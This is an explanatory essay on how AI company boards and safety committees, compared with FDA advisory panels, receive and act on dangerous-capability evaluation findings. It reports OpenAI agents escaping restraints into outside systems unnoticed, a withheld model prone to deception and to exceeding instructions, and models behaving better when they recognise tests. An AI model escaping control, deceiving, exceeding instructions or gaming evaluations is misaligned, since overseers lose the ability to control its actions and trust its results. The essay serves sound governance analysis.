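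The interviews suggest ways to improve the reports that committees receive. Members complained of enormous documents full of minor tables. Grant and colleagues also recommend presenting benefits and harms together, because wording affects decisions. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described by lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to gambling on saving everyone. When the same options were described by deaths, 78 percent preferred the gamble. A director might likewise react differently to reading that a model refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden requests than to reading that it accepts about one in twelve, so a report should give both figures.

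### Two accounts and a public vote

Before an FDA advisory committee meets, the company and the agency's staff usually each publish a review of the evidence. The staff often have the data on individual patients and can redo the company's analysis. The committee then questions both sides in an open meeting, often hears from members of the public, and usually votes. Most voting members are outside doctors and scientists, but some represent patients or consumers.

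If a company reports that its drug relieves pain, and FDA's staff reply that the benefit disappears once they count the patients who dropped out, the panel only has to decide whose way of counting the dropouts is more reasonable. That is much easier than discovering the problem itself. But hearing such a rebuttal may help specialists more than laypeople. In Levett and Kovera's study, an opposing expert made mock jurors warier but no better at spotting flaws.

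Advisory committee votes don't bind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings on human drugs between 2010 and 2021. By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes on new drugs, or 88 percent, excluding ties and votes that a later panel reversed or repeated.

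| Panel's vote on a new drug | FDA approved it | FDA had not approved it |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 142 (97%) | 5 (3%) |
| Against | 20 (33%) | 40 (67%) |

These decisions also agreed with the votes 88 percent of the time. Panels and agency both say yes to most drugs, so they would have agreed about 62 percent of the time even if FDA had approved the same share of drugs without regard to the votes. The remaining agreement could mean that panels persuade the agency, that they predict its decisions, or that it arranges meetings to get the answer it wants. Daval and colleagues couldn't tell which. Approvals after a negative vote came a median of almost two years later, often with new evidence and usually without the agency asking the panel again.

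None of this shows that the panels were right. Later trials provide a better test, and panels sometimes advise the FDA to wait for a trial's results. When a panel voted to defer a decision on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, the agency waited for the trial's results before allowing it. But it approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the results their panels had wanted to see were available. Directors who are unsure about a model could ask which test would settle the question and how soon the results would be ready.

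The FDA also largely controls whether a panel meets. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that panels reviewed over half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and 6 percent in 2021. The agency still followed most of the advice it received, but it asked for much less. An AI company could similarly weaken its safety committee by consulting it less often, without overruling it.

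### Conflicts, voting order and recent changes

Panel members often know a subject well because they have worked with the companies that make the drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues found in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006) that excluding members with financial conflicts would have made the votes less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but wouldn't have changed which side had the majority. Genevieve Pham-Kanter found in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) that members with financial ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote for it, while those with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. If the same is true of AI, a company should prefer an adviser who has tested models for several developers to one who has worked only for it.

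FDA panels once voted one member at a time, which allowed early votes to influence later ones. The agency switched to simultaneous voting in the late 2000s. Members now vote before they see how the others voted, then explain their reasons aloud. This requires no extra resources and should prevent the cascades seen in laboratory experiments from occurring during the vote, although members have already heard each other's opinions in the discussion.

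The agency also adds temporary members for particular meetings. According to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, they made up half of the participants at 88 meetings. FDA's decisions matched the temporary members' recommendations 87.5 percent of the time and the permanent members' 80.7 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If an AI company adds specialists this way, the committee should choose them, because a company that picks half the voters for each question could influence the answer.

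The system has been unsettled since 2025, when FDA said it would limit the role of industry employees on its panels and the head of its drug centre spoke of moving away from meetings about individual drugs. Panels still vote on individual products. One met in July 2026 to vote on therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

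*FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that another panel that month narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or useful. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* had reported a week earlier that agency staff were worried about conflicts of interest on the panel. A public vote and an independent staff review evidently don't guarantee that a panel will insist on good evidence, and much depends on who chooses its members.

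In September the FDA began a nationwide search for new scientific members and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). By December 1 the acting commissioner who announced the search had been replaced. Gardner (2026) reported that day, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, that some analysts expected no permanent commissioner for the rest of the president's term. It is too early to say how the new members will vote or how often the agency will consult them.

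### What AI evaluations have and lack

Four features make these medical committees' work easier, and AI evaluations share them unevenly.

| Feature | In medicine | In AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A rule set in advance | A numerical boundary for the main outcome | Capability thresholds, often in vague words |
| A second analysis | FDA staff rework the company's data | Outside tests of some models, often with limited time and access |
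| Two opposed accounts | The company and FDA's staff answer the same questions in public | Internal criticism at some companies, seldom an outside review of the same evidence |
| Later outcomes | The trial's final result, or a later trial | Later tests can reveal a missed capability, but a quiet year proves little |

An AI company can't simply copy a trial's stopping boundary. Trials need one because each extra check of the data adds a chance of mistaking luck for a benefit. But if a model breaks into a hardened network on its fiftieth attempt, the 49 earlier failures don't make the break-in a false alarm. The risk in testing a model is that the company will stop as soon as the results look reassuring. A rule set in advance should therefore state the minimum amount of testing required before anyone may report that a capability is absent. It could require, for example, the 149 failed runs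 needed to exclude a 2 percent success rate, using a prompting method that an outside specialist has approved. A director could check the number of runs herself and ask for the specialist's signature.

The rule should also cover results that fall in between. A company might decide in advance to strengthen safeguards after a single success in those 149 runs, while testers investigate. Without such a rule, staff who want to release the model could argue afterwards that the success was a fluke, and the directors would have to judge that argument with a release date approaching. AML12 is a reason not to make the rule automatic in both directions. A sensible compromise would let the committee be more cautious than the rule whenever it likes, but require written reasons and an outside opinion before it is less cautious.

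FDA staff can recalculate a drug trial's results but can't repeat a trial that took years, whereas an outside evaluator can often repeat an AI hacking test within days. Reanalyzing the data and repeating the test catch different mistakes. Someone who reworks the original logs may notice that the testers counted crashed runs as failures, while someone who reruns the test with better prompts may find a capability the first team missed. If a committee can do only one, it should probably choose new runs when the company reports that a capability is absent, since poor elicitation leaves little trace in the logs.

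Outcomes can also arrive quickly. OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra's cyber capabilities in 25 days, which few clinical trials could match. Biological findings will usually take longer, because a better test may need novices, a laboratory and several weeks of work. A reassuring finding about any model could also be overturned later if people find better ways to use the model, so the committee would need to see results from tests that continue after release.

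## How AI companies' boards and committees handle evaluation findings

An AI company's directors usually hear of an evaluation finding after the executives do, and sometimes after the executives have acted on it, whereas a drug trial's monitoring committee sees the results before the company does. The directors' influence depends on what the company lets them do and on whether anyone outside management reports to them, and Anthropic and OpenAI differ on both.

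### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the catastrophic risks its models pose, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide first, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards.

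Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. Each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date could be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report covered it. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But the duty to notify the board applies to Risk Reports, and the directors don't have to approve an ordinary release. The trustees may still know about a finding before a release, since the company must regularly brief them on training, capability tests and safeguards.

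The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models pose anyway. Involving them here is sensible, because they don't need expertise in virology to judge whether a competitor's carelessness excuses the company's own. But this requirement doesn't guard against false negatives. If testers wrongly conclude that a model can't help people make a virus, the report will rate the risk as low, and the executives won't need the argument about rivals. The board and the Trust therefore have a say mainly when the company already admits that the danger is high. The policy also doesn't specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role", so presumably the two executives do.

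Anthropic's board has more control over the rules than over individual decisions, since it approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. It does not approve the tests. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Frequent changes are a good reason not to fix the list in advance, but directors could still receive the current list before testing starts without approving it.

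Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research has been particularly hard to define. The company revised the definition in both April and July 2026, so a director who learned it in May had to learn a new one in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In a February update on its policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

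Even a candid report can be hard for non-technical readers to use. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The internal report on the model had disclosed this, and the company thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much. A retired general, for example, could easily have taken the disclosure for a technicality, although it affects whether a low score shows that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

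### The Trust and its outside reviewers

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors. In mid-2025 its members were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026. These people know a lot about health, charity, security and law, but none of them made a career of testing AI models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute.

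Since April 2026, Anthropic's trustees have been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, or of one section, so they can get expert help with questions they can't judge themselves, such as whether a virology test was sound. Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Under the policy, reviewers should understand how evaluations can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic and not depend entirely on AI companies for their income or reputation. They receive the report with almost nothing removed and, apart from confidential details, may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

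Without such a request, a full external review is required only if the company has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the second condition is met. A lawyer could judge this fairly well by comparing the public version with the full one. But the first condition depends on the company's own finding, and a dangerous result in biology alone wouldn't meet it.

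The reviewers' comments can also come late. They get the report within a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so directors could wait 37 days for a second opinion on a decision the executives have already made. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its first doubts about the model, so a review with Anthropic's 30-day limit could have finished after the release even if it had started on the day of the announcement.

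Published reviews have been useful but narrow. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. This kind of review helps directors because it separates the conclusion from the reasons for it. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment led to calls for regulation and concern about how close leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Neither review covered whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

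Directors may also hear from staff. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the board gets a quarterly summary of those reports. At least one director can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. With so many readers, somebody may well notice a serious error and speak up, unless they all share the same mistaken assumptions. This protection takes little effort, but it works for errors of judgment only if staff think a bad analysis counts as a breach.

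### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It is separate from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders and advises management.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member of the committee when the company set it up in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer. Christiano joined on September 9, 2026, six days after Astra's release. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human ratings while there.

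OpenAI's committee seems to have stronger powers than Anthropic's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on evaluations for major releases and that the committee could delay a release. During its 2025 restructuring, the company promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even when the model was within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee makes the final decision on releases such as Astra's.

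A company can release a model unless a committee objects, or it can require a recorded vote of approval first. Under the first arrangement, a committee that is busy, or hears about the model the night before, approves it by doing nothing. Under the second, somebody has to be satisfied before the model is released. OpenAI's published procedure of April 2025 lets management decide and the board reverse the decision, which is closer to the first arrangement.

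| Body | What it receives | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The draft Risk Report and the criticism of it | They decide |
| Anthropic's board | The same documents after the decision, and quarterly summaries of suspected breaches | Approves the report only when the argument about rivals plays a major part |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same documents after the decision, and regular briefings | As the board; it can also demand an external review |
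| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The testers' Capabilities Report | Recommends |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings on major releases and any reports it calls for | Can delay or halt a release |

Outsiders can't tell how often the committee uses its power. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that the committee had examined the release criteria and safety test results for its o1 model. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, he declined to say because its proceedings are confidential.

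The committee also can't learn from management what management doesn't know. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of their restraints and got into outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing. Even honest managers would have left this out of a briefing at the time. It is more useful for directors to ask how staff would have noticed such an event than to ask whether one has occurred.

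Some doubt also arose that summer about who was doing the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed. A director with no technical knowledge could resolve this by asking who ran the tests last year and this year, and whom each of them reports to.

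### The Astra decisions

Between August and late September 2026 OpenAI made four decisions that its committee might have been expected to shape.

| Decision | Reason OpenAI gave | What is publicly known of the committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| August 7: slow down Astra | It couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities | OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the committee |
| September 1: rate Astra Critical | More evidence and further evaluations | Not established |
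| September 3: release Astra | It had stronger safeguards in place | It reportedly had the final say, but its reasoning isn't public |
| Late September: withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did badly on alignment tests | Not established |

OpenAI's staff reached the August finding the night before the company announced it, so the directors had less than a day to consider it unless someone had warned them during testing. This probably did little harm, because management had chosen the cautious option. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some work and slowing the model down. A chief executive can take such precautions without a committee, and a committee that insisted on meeting first would only have delayed them.

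On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level. It said that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level and that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. The rating was a finding of fact, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid it. A lay director could take such a finding largely on trust.

The release was different because the company now wanted to go ahead with a model that it had itself put in the most dangerous category, and its case depended on whether the safeguards would work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that the model would reach paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following week. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group. If the committee was useful at any point, it was in deciding whether those restrictions were enough. There seems to be no public account of when the committee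 saw the evidence, what it asked, or whether anyone dissented.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This finding concerned how the model tends to behave, whereas the earlier Astra finding concerned what the model can do. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a bad score on a test of behaviour is much easier to believe than a good one.

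Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit, but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. He calls OpenAI's decision "seemingly unilateral". A committee vote would have only partly answered his objection. The committee is independent of the company's executives, but the public didn't choose its members and can't remove them.

The four decisions could reflect well on the committee, since staff who expect hard questions from Kolter may withdraw a weak model before it reaches him, just as researchers may drop a bad study before an ethics board sees it. It is equally possible that the executives decided everything and told the committee afterwards. OpenAI could largely settle which explanation is right by publishing the date the committee received each finding and how it voted. This information would not help an attacker, and US biosafety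 committees already publish more in their minutes.

The company might also involve the committee sooner. On September 28, the day the Wall Street Journal reported the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If the committee reviewed those documents, it would be judging a plan, as an ethics board does, when the company has less to lose from a refusal. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases.

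### Directors who weren't told

OpenAI's earlier board shows that formal power can be of little use to directors who lack information. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the board learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors couldn't know how well these worked.

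OpenAI had some excuse for the first complaint, since it regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and people could already use similar models through its developer service. Few boards would expect notice of a new interface. The second complaint is more relevant to evaluation findings, and Keach Hagey gives examples in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article. She reports that in late 2022 Altman claimed a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also started a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The outside directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

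Toner did not need machine learning expertise to catch the first discrepancy. She asked for a document and counted the approvals. The second discrepancy shows the limits of asking questions. Nobody at the meeting had given the directors any reason to ask about India, and they learned what had happened there by luck, from someone who had no official way to tell them.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him, including Toner, left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the events for the company concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. It also found that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. These findings weaken the popular story that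 safety-minded directors had discovered a dangerous model, but they don't contradict Toner's complaint, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive because they can't verify what he tells them.

### Does a board need an AI expert?

The outside directors in that case had three technical colleagues on the board who worked at OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and one of the best-known researchers in the field. Their knowledge was of little use to the outside directors while nobody passed it on. This is a good reason to doubt that adding an expert is enough to fix a board, and to care whether the expert also works for management.

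Regulators have had much the same argument about computer security. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that listed companies disclose which of their directors had cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the idea in 2023, persuaded that directors with broad experience of risk can often oversee management without being specialists. The SEC does require companies to disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert. The rule also states that naming one doesn't reduce the other members' duties, apparently to keep them from leaving the accounts to the expert.

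*Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) found that share prices tended to rise when companies appointed directors with accounting expertise to their audit committees. It found no such effect for directors with other financial experience, such as running a company. This suggests that investors value accounting expertise in particular, but it doesn't prove that the accountants caught more errors. The result fits the view that related expertise is a poor substitute for the specific expertise a committee needs.

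OpenAI's committee now has two specialist AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano. Kolter has published work on automatically generating text that makes chatbots ignore their safeguards, so he should be a good judge of whether Astra's safeguards would hold. Christiano knows how training can go wrong. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, but warns that these are subjective beliefs. Neither man does research in virology. If a biological finding came up, their colleagues might defer to them anyway, and they might be too polite or too busy to say that it was outside their field.

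A board without a specialist may instead defer to management, which is surely worse when management wants to release the model. A committee that can identify the right expert gains a lot by listening to them, and an expert who answers to the directors has less reason to please the executives, though it is easy to overstate how independent this makes the expert.

Christiano's former research centre housed the team that became METR, one of the outside groups now assessing OpenAI. He will understand METR's reports quickly, but he may be less inclined to question them than Seligman would be.

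### Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies involve their directors less in these decisions. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it would send its plans for handling a dangerous capability to internal councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind also said it aimed to tell the authorities if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that its safeguards didn't cover. Meta's framework of the same month left the decision to senior leaders.

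Committees made up of company employees probably understand an evaluation better than a lawyer and a general would, and they can meet at short notice. But they lack the independence that an outside director is supposed to provide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the closer comparison, and OpenAI has a second body above it.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had already announced a similar plan. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, says that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will send staff to work inside the company.

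Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees, and can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier tests. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

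The best part for a director is that the Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings. A director who has heard only from management would get a second account from people who had read the same transcripts. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public version, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. The committee will therefore know things the public doesn't about those models, which may well be the most capable. If there is a dispute over access, Transluce first raises it with its contact at OpenAI and can then escalate it to the company's executives and the committee.

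The arrangement improves on OpenAI's earlier terms. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to review and approve what outside testers published. Transluce has editorial control, subject to the redactions, and can say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions. The committee should copy one practice described in the older document. When outsiders reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating the worst that people could do with its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. A lawyer can use that kind of record to question the company's weakest reason for rejecting a recommendation.

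Critics think the access falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

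The restriction on conversations matters more than it may seem. The employee in the hallway in 2022 was not on anybody's list, and someone with doubts about a test is unlikely to raise them if the company will hear about the conversation first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's pilot with Transluce and the choice of partners, but thinks OpenAI may be retreating from Altman's pledge. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. The pilot includes an escalation route but lasts only six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

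The pilot also won't show the committee whether OpenAI has underestimated a model's ability to design a virus, because Transluce is mostly examining whether the company's tests reveal how models behave. Detecting an underestimate would take an assessor who could rerun the capability tests with better prompts.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it. This is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if it were published before it was fixed. The committee should hear about the flaw at the start of this period, because it may have to decide on a release before the period ends.

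### Auditors

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements a voluntary accord the companies signed with the White House in September. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as part of how it meets its commitments under the accord, a claim he finds plausible.

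An AI company could keep a promise to hire an auditor while its management chose the auditor, set the questions and received the report, so the findings might never reach the safety committee. US law closed this gap for financial audits in 2002 by requiring a listed company's audit committee to hire and oversee the outside auditor, who reports directly to the committee. An AI company's safety committee could insist on the same arrangement now, before management signs the contract. The minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027, would be an obvious place to require it of every company they cover.

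Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so they can't help a board that considers a model before then.

An annual audit would suit some of a committee's tasks better than others. An auditor can check whether the company ran every test it had promised, whether directors received the results, and whether anyone altered a report before it reached them. Most of these checks can wait a year, but the strength of the evidence about a particular model has to be assessed much sooner. OpenAI went from its first doubts about Astra to a release in less than a month. To assess evidence that quickly, directors need someone who is already inside the company when the finding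 arrives and can call them without asking the chief executive first.
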